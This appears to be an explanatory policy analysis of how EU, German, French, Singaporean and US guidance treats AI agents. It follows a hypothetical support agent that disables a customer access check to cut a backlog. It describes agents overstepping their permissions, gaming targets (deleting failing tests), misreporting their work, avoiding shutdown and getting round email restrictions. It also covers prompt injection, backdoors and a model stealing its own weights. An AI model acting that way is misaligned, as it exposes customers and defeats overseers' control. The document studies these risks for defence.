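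The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it is. The developer must define risk tiers for loss of control in advance. Under the European Commission's wording, signatories must define these tiers by a model's capabilities and "may additionally" consider its propensities. A company could therefore base its tiers for loss of control entirely on capabilities, without using the listed propensities.

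There is a decent argument for doing so, because researchers can measure abilities more reliably than inclinations, and a model's inclination to evade oversight matters less if it is unable to. But the shortcut required only the ability to change a setting, so a tier based on advanced capabilities would not separate the agents that take such shortcuts from those that don't.

The EU code's safety measures are more clearly aimed at the model's own behavior. Developers might remove training data that would teach a model bad habits, such as giving a false account of its reasoning. They might also monitor its inputs and outputs, or defend against its ability to undermine their other safeguards. For agents in particular, the code suggests ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Signatories can choose other measures, but the code still *names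 the risk and gives controls aimed at it*, which is the fullest of the four possible answers.

Signatories must give the AI Office a report on all this by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. For their most capable models, they must normally update the report at least every six months. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, so that officials don't see only examples the company picked.

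The report must specify how the developer intends the model to behave, including which principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. This is useful because misalignment is hard to establish unless somebody wrote down what the model was supposed to do. The phone company had only an instruction to cut the backlog and assumed that the agent would keep the access check.

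Serious incidents have deadlines of their own, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model was involved in, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
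| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. None of the deadlines depends on finding an attacker. The exposure of the phone customer's call records might fall into the last row if it broke data protection law.

The developer has to add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. With that information, an investigator could probably tell whether the cause was the hidden instruction or the shortcut, which was impossible to tell from the log in the example. The developer must then submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

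The model's developer may never hear about the incident. The phone company has not signed the EU code, and the code does not require it to report the incident to anyone. Signatories promise only to make reporting easier for customers and others, and to monitor sources such as the press and incident databases.

### The model as an insider

An insider threat is normally a person with legitimate access who turns against the organization, such as a disgruntled employee. The glossary in the European Commission's code defines the term as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Signatories must decide which threat actors they are defending against and include insiders among them, so a company's own model counts as a possible adversary.

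The EU code calls for developers to protect themselves against a model that steals its own weights or sabotages their work, even if no one directed it to. No British or American security document from 2025 goes this far. The EU approach is a good way to bring misalignment into security, because security teams already know how to handle insiders by limiting their access, monitoring them and not relying on their good intentions.

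The specific measures are weaker than the definition. To stop a model from copying itself out, developers should run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach, which makes sense whether or not an attacker is behind the attempt. To prevent sabotage of training and use, the suggested measure is to check training data for signs of tampering. This would find a human saboteur but could easily miss a model that had developed bad objectives from clean data. The security appendix includes background checks and periodic integrity tests for staff but no equivalent test for the model, though the evaluations in the rest of the chapter partly make up for this.

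The security commitment also applies only at the developer, where it protects models from unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft. A developer need not follow it for a model that is weaker than one anybody can download, and the commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights. It wouldn't apply to the phone company's support desk, where the agent, which wasn't hostile in any ordinary sense, had free access to the customer accounts but no access to its own weights.

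### Who is bound, and what the Commission can enforce

The chapter applies only to companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to organizations that deploy agents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of total computation. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its obligations, according to a statement that the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act reproduces in *AI Act Documents*. The drafters asked developers to consider the tools and software around the model, as far as they can foresee them, but the chapter does not cover the phone company's choice of an administrator login.

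The legal duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and have models recalled, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

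The AI Office has considerable powers over misaligned models. It can ask a developer how it assessed loss of control, have experts test the model and, if the risk is serious enough, have the model taken off the market. Neither CISA nor the NCSC has similar powers over AI developers. But the Commission enforces the Act, so a developer that ignored the EU code would be in breach only if it had not met Article 55 by other means. Article 55 doesn't mention alignment, so a developer might contest how much alignment work it requires.

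For the phone company, older and more general laws matter more. Telecom operators fall under the EU's directive on network security, NIS2, which requires them to manage risks from all hazards, including accidents. An operator that reports a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and, where applicable, indicate whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. This implies that an incident can be reportable even when no such act is suspected. Data protection law also counts an accidental disclosure as a breach. An operator could therefore have to report the damage from an agent's shortcut under both laws, though neither mentions agents.

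### ENISA

The AI Office oversees a few large developers, which leaves out the many organizations that use their models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could have covered those organizations, since its mandate is broad enough to include accidents. It is uncertain whether ENISA had issued guidance specifically on agents by October 2026, so one has to infer its position from its wider work on AI and threats.

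Some of ENISA's older work covers more than attacks. *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) listed unintentional damage and failures or malfunctions among its categories of threat to AI, alongside hostile acts. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), published well before agents were common, distinguished two senses of AI cybersecurity. The narrow sense is protection against attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the broad sense adds qualities that make AI trustworthy, such as robustness, accuracy and human oversight. The shortcut falls only under the broad sense, which by the yardstick covers it *by effect*. Neither publication is about an agent that pursues the wrong objective.

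ENISA's annual threat landscape reports, which probably have more readers, have instead moved away from threats that involve no attacker. The 2021 report included "non-malicious threats", such as human error and misconfigured systems, among its nine main groups of threats. The 2022 list had no such group. The October 2025 report was mostly about criminals, state-backed hackers and activists. It covered AI as a tool for attackers, for instance to write convincing phishing messages, and as a target.

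ENISA's threat landscape, its most visible publication, is about adversaries, so it excludes misbehavior without an attacker. That seems reasonable for such a report, but a security manager who relied on it to decide what to prepare for would find no reason to prepare for an agent that takes a shortcut.

### BSI and ANSSI

National agencies have been more active on agents, and Germany's BSI started early. In July 2023, it warned in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that hidden instructions were an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into other software. Few organizations at the time had agents that could do much with such an instruction.

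The main publication of 2025 was a joint one. BSI and ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025) has the subtitle "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", and LLM stands for large language model. *Zero trust* is an approach to security in which a network keeps checking the identity and permissions of every user and device, and doesn't assume that anything already inside it is safe. The agencies applied this to language models through six principles:

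- authentication and authorization
- restrictions on inputs and outputs
- sandboxing
- monitoring, reporting and control
- threat intelligence
- awareness

The paper sets out to reduce evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, all of which need an attacker. Evasion here means feeding a model input that makes it misbehave, and includes indirect prompt injection. The paper's list of risks therefore excludes the shortcut, which needs no attacker. The agencies did advise against blindly trusting a model's outputs and automated actions, but they did so because the system is "potentially compromised", according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025).

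This is slightly surprising, because zero trust doesn't depend on a compromise. One could also refuse to trust a model because it may have misunderstood its job, and the paper's remedies would still work. ANSSI's notice of the paper (2026) highlights limits on access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. If the phone company had required a person to approve changes to security settings, the agent could not have switched off the access check, whatever its reason for trying.

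Identity checks would have helped less, because the agent had a valid login. Zero trust works against an agent's shortcuts only if somebody has set the permissions with shortcuts in mind, or has at least kept them narrow. According to Privacy Daily, the two agencies warned that risks may remain even for those who follow every principle.

A later BSI guide covers only evasion attacks. BSI recommends filters, careful prompt design and organizational measures, but concedes that no single "bullet proof solution" exists, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. BSI regards agents as especially at risk. The harms the guide is meant to prevent include "unintended actions", in The Decoder's words, but here too an attacker causes them.

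The two agencies do not think only about attackers. *Generative AI Models* (2024), BSI's general guide for companies and public authorities, divides the risks of language models into those that arise in proper use, those that come from misuse and those that come from attacks. The first group includes invented facts, insecure program code and people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. BSI therefore already treated harm without an attacker as part of its remit, but it had errors in mind. An agent that finds an effective but unwelcome way to meet its target is a different problem, which checking answers for accuracy will not reveal.

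ANSSI's recommendations on generative AI, also from 2024, include a blunter rule against letting AI systems automatically carry out critical actions on an organization's computer systems. That rule would have stopped the phone company's agent in all three versions of the example. But it also rules out much of what companies want agents for, and the joint paper's human supervision of critical decisions looks more workable.

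BSI may go further. While the agent software OpenClaw was attracting attention, osna.fm reported in *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw* that, according to a spokesperson, the agency was working on security criteria and best practices for agents. Despite the headline, the spokesperson described work in progress. The dangers mentioned were criminals using agents for cyberattacks and the growing difficulty of telling people from bots online, neither of which suggests that misaligned objectives were the agency's main concern.

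No EU agency signed the joint guidance of May 2026, which includes risks from agents' own behavior in its scope. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists issuers only from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the absence of EU agencies doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed. Their absence wasn't inevitable, though, because Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI had endorsed the British and American guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023. A German phone company can still follow the joint guidance, but BSI has not endorsed its treatment of misaligned agents. The EU code covers misalignment in more detail, but it is meant for the company that built the model.

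## Singapore's two documents on agents, October 2025 to mid-2026

Singapore's guidance is mainly for organizations that deploy agents, a group that the EU's rules for model developers largely leave out. Its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published draft guidance on securing agents in October 2025 and the final version in June 2026. The digital regulator, IMDA, published a framework for governing agents in January 2026. Both documents are voluntary, and only IMDA's includes much about agents that go wrong without an attacker.

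CSA and IMDA are closely connected. CSA belongs to the Prime Minister's Office, but the digital ministry manages it (CSA, 2025) and also oversees IMDA. The minister, Josephine Teo, is also in charge of cybersecurity and announced the draft at the Singapore International Cyber Week conference. So if CSA leaves a subject out, it makes sense to check whether IMDA has covered it before concluding that Singapore overlooked it.

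### What CSA's addendum leaves out

CSA's document is an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems and is meant for "system owners", which would include the phone company in the earlier example. CSA took public comments on the draft from October 22 to December 31, 2025, and released the final text on June 17, 2026, according to its notice of *Securing Agentic AI*.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the scope clause, the addendum's controls address "the cybersecurity threats and risks relevant to agentic AI systems". The addendum "does not specifically address AI safety", fairness, transparency or inclusion, and it does not cover people using AI to carry out cyberattacks and scams.

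The clause therefore contains two exclusions that are easy to confuse. The one for cyberattacks and scams concerns criminals whose AI does what they want, such as writing convincing phishing emails. The phone company's agent switched off an access check that nobody wanted switched off, so the AI safety exclusion is the relevant one.

In Singapore, that term very probably includes misalignment, since the Singapore Consensus, the 2025 research agenda on AI safety, covers loss of control. A reader who knew that agenda would conclude that CSA was leaving out misaligned objectives.

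The exclusion also predates the addendum. CSA set AI safety aside in much the same terms in its 2024 guidelines, when most AI systems could do little more than answer questions. Safety problems, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, were then fairly easy to separate from security problems, such as somebody stealing the chatbot's data. Agents make the two harder to separate, because an agent that removes a safeguard from a customer database creates both kinds of problem. CSA kept the distinction for agents, although it acknowledges that some of its controls may also help with safety.

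### Rogue actions

Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* describes how CSA sorts the risks to agents into three layers. The first is ordinary software flaws, which agents have because they run on ordinary software. The second is the weaknesses they inherit from language models, including prompt injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions). The third is the risks that are new with agents, which are "rogue actions" and the disclosure of sensitive data.

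The law firms define rogue actions differently. Baker McKenzie says they occur when agents perform "unintended or harmful tasks", which could cover almost anything. Rajah & Tann Asia also gives a cause, "ambiguous or malicious instructions". The definitions are compatible, but the second is more useful because it explicitly includes ambiguous instructions, which can occur without an attacker.

A rogue action in CSA's sense therefore does not require an attacker, unlike the "rogue agents" in the six agencies' joint guidance. CSA's two new risks closely match a pair in Google's May 2025 paper on agent security, and CSA may well have taken them from there. Google's paper also includes cases without an attacker, such as an agent that is asked to email "Mike" and picks the wrong Mike.

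The phone company's shortcut is less clearly a rogue action. The manager told the agent to cut the ticket backlog but thought it too obvious to mention that the access check should stay on. The instruction was incomplete, rather than ambiguous in the way that "Mike" is. One can still call it ambiguous because it allowed a reading that nobody wanted, and I think most security staff would accept this.

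But suppose the manager had added "and leave the access check on", and the agent had switched it off anyway. The definition would no longer fit, because that instruction is neither ambiguous nor malicious. CSA's term does not obviously cover an agent that understands what people want and acts against it, although this is the more worrying case.

CSA's definition of the other new risk, data disclosure, requires an attacker who manipulates an agent into revealing private information, perhaps by guiding it through a series of steps that each look legitimate. In the phone company example, a stranger obtained a customer's call records without manipulating the agent, because the check was off. Under CSA's scheme, that leak would count only as a consequence of a rogue action.

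### The threat list

Annex A of the addendum breaks the threats down further. CSA seems to have drawn on a list from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software security flaws. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) commented on "OWASP threat T10" in the draft and praised the "comprehensive list of threats".

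OWASP's February 2025 list of threats to agents includes misaligned and deceptive behavior as entry T7. Its examples include a trading agent that breaks regulatory limits to reach a profit target, a shortcut much like the phone company's, and an agent that acts to avoid being shut down. OWASP's remedies include training models to refuse harmful tasks, having a person confirm high-risk actions, keeping logs, and testing whether an agent's behavior is consistent with its stated reasoning.

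CSA probably took over the whole list. If it did, its addendum names misalignment as a threat in an annex, even though its scope clause sets AI safety aside. The entry would also bring in remedies aimed partly at the agent's own behavior, especially the search for deception. That would be the fullest of the four possible answers, at least on paper.

I wouldn't put much weight on the inclusion of T7, because an agency that adopts a standard list gets every entry on it, including those it might not have chosen. A company that uses the addendum would also probably spend most of its time on the risk assessment, where it would have to look up T7 and work out how a misaligned agent might behave in its systems.

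The entry the chamber did comment on, T10, covers overwhelming the people who supervise an agent. OWASP describes this mainly as something an attacker might exploit. But an agent with 4,000 open tickets could also wear out its supervisors by asking for approval on each one, until somebody started approving requests without reading them.

### Mapping a workflow

In the addendum's risk assessment, CSA combines threat modelling with a review of the agent's autonomy and capabilities to find where the agent might cause trouble. Threat modelling means working out what might go wrong at each point in a system and who might cause it. CSA suggests complementing threat modelling with *taint tracing*, which follows untrusted data through the system to see what that data can influence.

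| Part of the assessment | What the phone company would find | Would it reveal the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent works all day without approval | Not by itself, but it shows that nobody would step in |
| Threat modelling | The agent's login reaches the access check | Only if somebody considers what the agent might do unprompted |
| Taint tracing | Text from strangers can influence a security setting | Sometimes |
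| Capabilities | The agent can change security settings | Quite possibly |

Taint tracing is designed for the version of the example in which an attacker hides an instruction in a ticket. Because customers write the tickets, the company marks their text as tainted and traces it through the model and the agent's tools. It finds that text in a ticket could lead to a change to the access check. The company could then block that path or have a person approve any such change.

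The same approval might stop the shortcut. The model doesn't clearly separate instructions from outside data, so a cautious engineer will treat everything it does after reading a ticket as tainted. If the agent reads an ordinary complaint and then decides by itself to switch off the check, the company will still have to approve the change.

Taint tracing shows who might have influenced an action, so it helps little when nobody did. The protection disappears if the agent never reads the complaint. The agent might look only at the company's own figures, notice that most open tickets are waiting for a code, and remove the wait. Those figures come from a trusted database, so there is no taint to trace. The temporary worker who tells the agent to turn the check off poses a similar problem, since the company would probably trust text from its own staff.

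The review of capabilities is more promising, because a company can list what an agent can do without imagining an attacker. CSA groups these capabilities into cognitive, interaction and operational ones. Someone who wrote "can change security settings" next to "handles support tickets" would probably ask why a support agent needed to do that. The security company CrowdStrike welcomed the draft's focus on capabilities in its *Request for Comment Response* (2025), though as part of a general endorsement.

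The assessment has no step for examining the goal, and CSA's published example of mapping starts from attackers. Engineers who analyze hazards in aircraft or chemical plants often start instead from the losses they want to avoid and work back to the actions that could cause them, whether or not anybody intends harm. Similarly, the phone company could ask what the easiest way to reduce the number of open tickets is, and whether it would be happy if the agent did that, which might take ten minutes.

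Deciding when to repeat the assessment is also difficult. CSA wants organizations to repeat it throughout a system's life, and Baker McKenzie advise them to do so after significant system changes. A manager who gives an agent a new target has not obviously changed the system, because the model, tools and permissions stay the same. But the new target gives the agent a reason to remove the access check.

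After the assessment, the company decides which risks to deal with first, chooses controls and considers what risk remains. The controls include limits on access, separate environments, checks on inputs and outputs, human oversight and continuous monitoring. Narrower access and human oversight would help most against the shortcut. By the earlier standard, the addendum's main text covers the shortcut *by effect*. It does so more strongly than a purely technical list of attacks would, because rogue actions can follow from an ambiguous instruction.

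Many companies will buy agents as ready-made online services and have little say in their design. CSA expects the assessment to help them raise specific concerns with the vendor and ask what controls already exist. This could be especially useful for misalignment, because the vendor may know how the model behaves under pressure, while only the customer knows what the agent's login gives it access to. But the division of responsibility between them is still being worked out, according to Rajah & Tann Asia, so either could assume the other had checked for shortcuts.

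CSA illustrates the method with coding assistants, systems that sign up new clients and systems that detect fraud. All of these can take shortcuts. A coding assistant can delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, and an agent that signs up clients can go faster by skipping identity checks. A fraud detector could reduce its backlog by flagging fewer transactions. The method does not include a question about such shortcuts, known as specification gaming. If CSA added one, these would be good examples for teaching companies what to look for.

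### What the consultation asked for

The American chamber sent its comments on December 30, 2025, a day before the deadline. It represents nearly 650 companies, so its priorities are of some interest, although one response can't stand for all of them. It was pleased that the addendum was not mandatory. Several of its requests were for more practical detail:

- how to detect and trace tainted data without building expensive new systems
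- what counts as "adequate" human oversight, especially of irreversible decisions
- how to supervise agents that act faster than people can follow
- how to apply existing rules on personal data to agents

None of these was about misaligned or deceptive behavior, but the questions about oversight are relevant to it, because a supervisor has to know which decisions need attention whether an attacker or the agent itself is behind them. To reduce risk, however, the chamber itself suggested regular penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. That would test the phone company's defenses against outsiders but could easily not test how the agent responds to its target.

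The chamber also wanted CSA to refer to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Of the chamber's requests, this one could probably have widened the addendum the most, because the standard covers the risks of AI generally and not only attacks. The chamber's stated aim was more modest, to have companies document, evaluate and report on their agents consistently.

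There is no sign that CSA moved the boundary between security and safety after the consultation. In June it described the final text almost word for word as it had described the draft in October, with the same example of looking for threat actors and the same three use cases. Both versions include taint tracing, and the addendum remained voluntary.

This continuity is a little surprising, because in those eight months CAISI and the six agencies had both treated agents' own behavior as a security risk. CSA may have seen no need to do the same in June, since IMDA had by then written about unintended actions.

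### CSA's discussion paper

CSA also produced a shorter discussion paper, also called *Securing Agentic AI*, with the research organization FAR.AI. FAR.AI's safety research covers deception by AI models as well as their weaknesses under attack, so a reader might expect the paper to discuss misalignment at length.

*Securing Agentic AI* nevertheless opens with a focus on attackers. Its call to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability would cover the shortcut because of its effects, but the next sentence narrows the subject to how "attackers could exploit agentic features" to compromise a system, which weakens the case for a broad scope.

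Some of the paper's advice would help even without an attacker. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the paper recommends giving each agent a traceable identity linked to an accountable person. The paper also advises users to read approval prompts carefully and, in sensitive settings, to act as auditors or as red-team testers, who deliberately try to make a system fail. A tester with access to the phone company's agent might well discover the shortcut, provided someone suggested giving the agent an impossible target as well as a malicious ticket.

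CSA's addendum is better evidence of the agency's position than the paper, which is a contribution to a debate. Still, the paper begins with attackers even though CSA wrote it with a safety organization. CSA knew people who worked on AI safety, so a lack of contacts cannot by itself explain why the addendum excludes the subject.

### IMDA's framework

IMDA launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on January 22, 2026. Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* notes that IMDA invited organizations to send comments and case studies. More than 60 organizations contributed feedback to version 1.5, which appeared on May 20, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. IMDA expanded the guidance but kept its four main parts.

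IMDA starts from what an agent might do wrong, whether or not an attacker is involved. According to Inside Privacy, an agent may invent a faulty plan, misuse a tool or call a tool that doesn't exist. Prompt injection can cause some of these failures, as can the model's own mistakes. Possible results include erroneous or unauthorized actions, unfair outcomes, data breaches and disruption to connected systems.

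The phone company's shortcut fits IMDA's list better than CSA's. Switching off the access check was plausibly an unauthorized action, and it led to a data breach and the loss of a customer's phone service. IMDA's list covers all three, and none of them requires an attacker.

IMDA also considers groups of agents. One agent's error can spread to others that rely on its work, and agents working in parallel may compete or coordinate in ways nobody planned. For instance, the phone company might have a second agent that restores any security setting it finds switched off. The two agents could then repeatedly undo each other's work, even though both were following their instructions.

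The framework's four parts are limiting the risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users meet their own responsibilities. Many of the controls, such as giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, also appear in security guidance. IMDA adds that organizations should first decide whether an agent is suitable for the task at all, considering how much damage it could do and whether its actions are reversible. For example, an organization can easily reopen a closed ticket, but it can't undo the disclosure of call records to a stranger.

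Some of the controls deal more directly with misunderstanding. Organizations might have an agent summarize its instructions and ask for clarification before it starts, and log its plan and reasoning so that a user can check them. At the phone company, the summary would probably have been "reduce the number of open tickets", and the manager would have agreed. The plan would have revealed more than the summary, provided that it included switching off the access check and somebody read it in time.

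Both controls rely on the agent to give an honest and complete account of itself. That is a reasonable assumption if the agent has merely misread a request. But an agent hiding its intentions could give a sensible summary and then do something else, so these controls are much better suited to ambiguity than to deception.

Testing for compliance with company policy is probably the framework's best protection against shortcuts. IMDA wants organizations to check, before deployment and in realistic conditions, whether an agent completes its tasks accurately, follows policy, uses its tools properly and copes with errors and unusual cases. For the phone company, realistic conditions would have to include hundreds of customers who never respond to the code, because an agent has little reason to remove the check when everybody answers promptly.

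For deployment, IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, monitoring them continuously and being able to intervene in real time. If the phone company had started with 100 tickets, far fewer customers would have been at risk. An alert for changes to security settings would have helped even more. An alert based on the number of open tickets might have missed the problem, because the backlog was falling quickly.

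Under the framework, customers who deal with an agent should know what data it can use and how to reach a person. The customer whose number moved to somebody else's SIM card would have had good reason to call the company, possibly well before anybody there noticed. IMDA also wants staff to learn how agents commonly fail, and worries that they will lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work. Staff who had handled tickets themselves would be more likely to suspect a problem when half the backlog vanished in an afternoon.

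### Where Singapore puts misalignment

The two documents suggest a division of labor in which CSA deals with attackers and, through its notion of rogue actions, with some badly worded instructions, while IMDA deals with unintended actions more generally and gives controls for them. This fits CSA's legal mandate, which centers on intruders. A Singaporean phone company that followed both documents would have a decent chance of preventing the shortcut.

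The evidence does not establish that CSA assigned misalignment to IMDA. CSA's draft addendum appeared three months before IMDA's framework, so CSA could not have had the published framework in mind when it first set AI safety aside for agents. When CSA announced the final text, it told organizations to read the addendum alongside its own 2024 guidelines and did not mention IMDA's framework. A security team could therefore follow CSA's advice and never learn that another part of the same ministry had covered what CSA left out.

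The division also works better for mistakes than for misaligned objectives. IMDA's controls are well designed for an agent that makes a bad plan, exceeds its authority or misreads its instructions. The risks Inside Privacy describes do not include an agent that deceives its supervisors or resists shutdown. In CSA's addendum, such an agent probably appears only in a threat list borrowed from OWASP. Singapore's serious discussion of the problem is mostly in its research agenda.

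## The US request for information on agent security, January to May 2026

On January 8, 2026, CAISI, the US government's model-testing center, published a request for information that listed misaligned objectives among the security risks of agents. Singapore's cybersecurity agency, by contrast, set AI safety aside when it wrote about agents. A request for information is only a set of questions to the public. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, responses were due by March 9 and would inform voluntary guidelines. Listing misalignment as a risk would matter to companies mainly if those guidelines also covered it.

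### CAISI's categories of risk

CAISI asked about risks that come from the models inside agents, rather than flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication. It sorted these risks into three categories, any of which could affect the phone company in the earlier example.

| Category | How the phone company's access check might go off |
|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks, in training or in use | The agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a support ticket |
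| Backdoors that somebody planted in the model | The agent disables the check whenever a ticket contains a certain phrase, because someone built the model to do so |
| Uncompromised models whose behavior still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity | The agent disables the check because it is holding up the queue |

CAISI gave specification gaming and misaligned objectives as examples of the risk from uncompromised models. These are only examples, so a plain mistake can also count. The test is harm to security, which makes the category fairly easy to apply. The phone company would only have to work out whether data had leaked, changed or become unreachable, not what its agent was trying to achieve.

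In its press release four days later, NIST described the same category as harm that can occur "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The two descriptions usually cover the same cases, but they differ if the agent reads a malicious ticket, ignores it, and later switches off the access check to shorten the queue. The model has then received adversarial input, although nobody has compromised it. An investigator who found the ticket would very likely blame the ticket for what the agent did.

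### Misalignment that harms no data

The category covers only behavior that harms confidentiality, availability or integrity, so some misaligned behavior falls outside it. For example, the phone company's agent might tell its manager that it called every customer before closing their tickets, when it had called none of them. If it wrote this in the customers' records, the records would be wrong, which is a loss of integrity. If it only told the manager in a chat, the manager might make bad decisions, but the agent would have leaked nothing, altered no customer data and blocked nobody's access.

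Under CAISI's wording, deception and resistance to shutdown count as security risks only when they threaten a system or its data, although both are major concerns for people who worry about misalignment. An agent that talks customers out of justified complaints would therefore not count, nor would one that ignores an order to stop but otherwise does its job well.

Anthropic (2026) made a related point in its comment on the request. In one example, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Anthropic argues that this is not technically a breach of confidentiality, because the agent was allowed to read every document it used.

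That is probably too strict. Database specialists have long treated it as a security problem when someone can infer a secret from individually harmless records, and the employees would say that the company had failed to keep their pay confidential. The calendar message is a better example of the gap, since it may bypass a restriction that the company set on purpose without revealing anything secret.

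### Exclusions and legal authority

CAISI did not want feedback on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks. It also excluded general questions about generative AI security and chatbots that don't act autonomously. Unlike Singapore's CSA, CAISI did not exclude AI safety, and the statute it cited as its authority covers AI safety.

An agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative is hard to classify, because the result is a cyberattack but nobody has misused the agent. CAISI's category for uncompromised models plausibly covers it, since CAISI didn't specify whose data had to be at risk.

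CAISI's main argument for the request was that insecure agents are less reliable and useful, so companies will adopt them more slowly and American competitiveness will suffer. By this reasoning, a misaligned agent could concern CAISI simply because businesses would hesitate to buy it. CAISI also mentioned future dangers to critical infrastructure and public safety, including chemical and biological weapons.

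### The questions

CAISI asked 24 main questions under five headings, and none was specifically about uncompromised models. The terms "misaligned" and "specification gaming" appear only in the background section. A commenter could raise these problems in answer to the general questions about risks and controls, but one who skipped the background would have little reason to. CAISI's example of a control inside the model was making it more robust to prompt injection.

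CAISI asked how far organizations had got with ways to undo or roll back an agent's "unwanted actions". This is the one question that applies with or without an attacker, since a rollback tool works the same way in both cases. CAISI included it among nine questions that people with little time should answer first.

A rollback, however, cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's call records to a stranger. Mallah (2026) regards this as the basic difficulty with undoing actions in *NIST RFI Response*, the comment from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Sent messages and settled payments often can't be reversed by the time anyone starts a rollback. He therefore recommends designing agents to prefer reversible actions, delaying outgoing actions, and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible.

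### Commenters who wrote about attackers

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) surveyed the responses in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They report that CAISI received more than 80 substantive comments, with a consensus that indirect prompt injection was the main threat. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents rather than build a new one.

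The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit that large AI developers support, listed four concerns: rogue actions, disclosure of sensitive data, attacks on a model's integrity, and unsafe configuration. It defined a rogue action as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating" behavior, which would include the phone company's shortcut. But the only cause it discussed was prompt injection, which it called a core driver. It did not mention misaligned objectives or specification gaming.

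The Forum did recommend work on making agents reliable enough for high-stakes uses, and its concern about unsafe configuration would apply to the administrator's login that the phone company gave its agent. A company that followed the Forum's advice might well prevent the shortcut. Still, it is a little odd that the Forum, whose members build the most capable models, discussed harmful behavior by agents but left out the models' own objectives, which CAISI had just raised.

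The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, concentrated on hostile states in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026). Most of the risks the paper describes involve Russia, China or Iran using backdoors, prompt injection or poisoned data. It mentions "goal overreach" once, at the end of a list of things that can go wrong.

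Siskind and colleagues recommend an engineering method that is much broader than their account of the threat. It comes from Idaho National Laboratory and, like hazard analysis in aircraft design, works back from the outcomes an organization cannot accept. An engineer at the phone company who started from a stranger taking over a customer's number would soon list what could switch off the access check. That list would include the agent, because its login lets it do so, whether or not anyone had thought about misalignment. Siskind and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best for clearly defined scenarios and that organizations also need monitoring for dangers they cannot define in advance.

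### Commenters who wrote about uncompromised models

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) focuses on the risk from uncompromised models. The five researchers who wrote it expected most commenters to concentrate on attacks and backdoors. They argued that an agent can be dangerous without being misaligned, because unreliability can cause similar damage.

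The study tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. Agents often behaved differently when they repeated the same task, or failed when the same request was reworded. Most could not predict which tasks they were likely to get wrong. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models became steadily more accurate but only marginally more reliable. Newer models may do better, although larger ones were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task.

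Suppose the phone company's agent takes a shortcut by switching off the access check in one run out of five, on average. A tester who ran the agent once would miss the problem 80% of the time, and one who ran it five times would still miss it about a third of the time.

Reliability is still different from alignment, since an agent that switched off the access check every time would be perfectly consistent. Another of the Princeton researchers' measures could catch this behavior, because it tracks how often an agent breaks predefined constraints and how much harm results. But somebody would have to write down "leave the access check on" as a constraint, and the trouble at the phone company began when nobody thought to do so.

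The researchers also proposed borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat a system's internal failures as seriously as an attack. Car makers, for instance, have a standard for cases where every component works as designed but the car is still unsafe. The shortcut fits that description well, and security teams could learn more from the standard than from another list of attacks.

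Mallah went further on misalignment, describing a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses legitimate access to pursue objectives its owner never gave it. Defenses against intruders don't stop it because it is already inside. It can accumulate data and passwords through steps that are each permitted, and it has no colleagues who might notice it behaving strangely.

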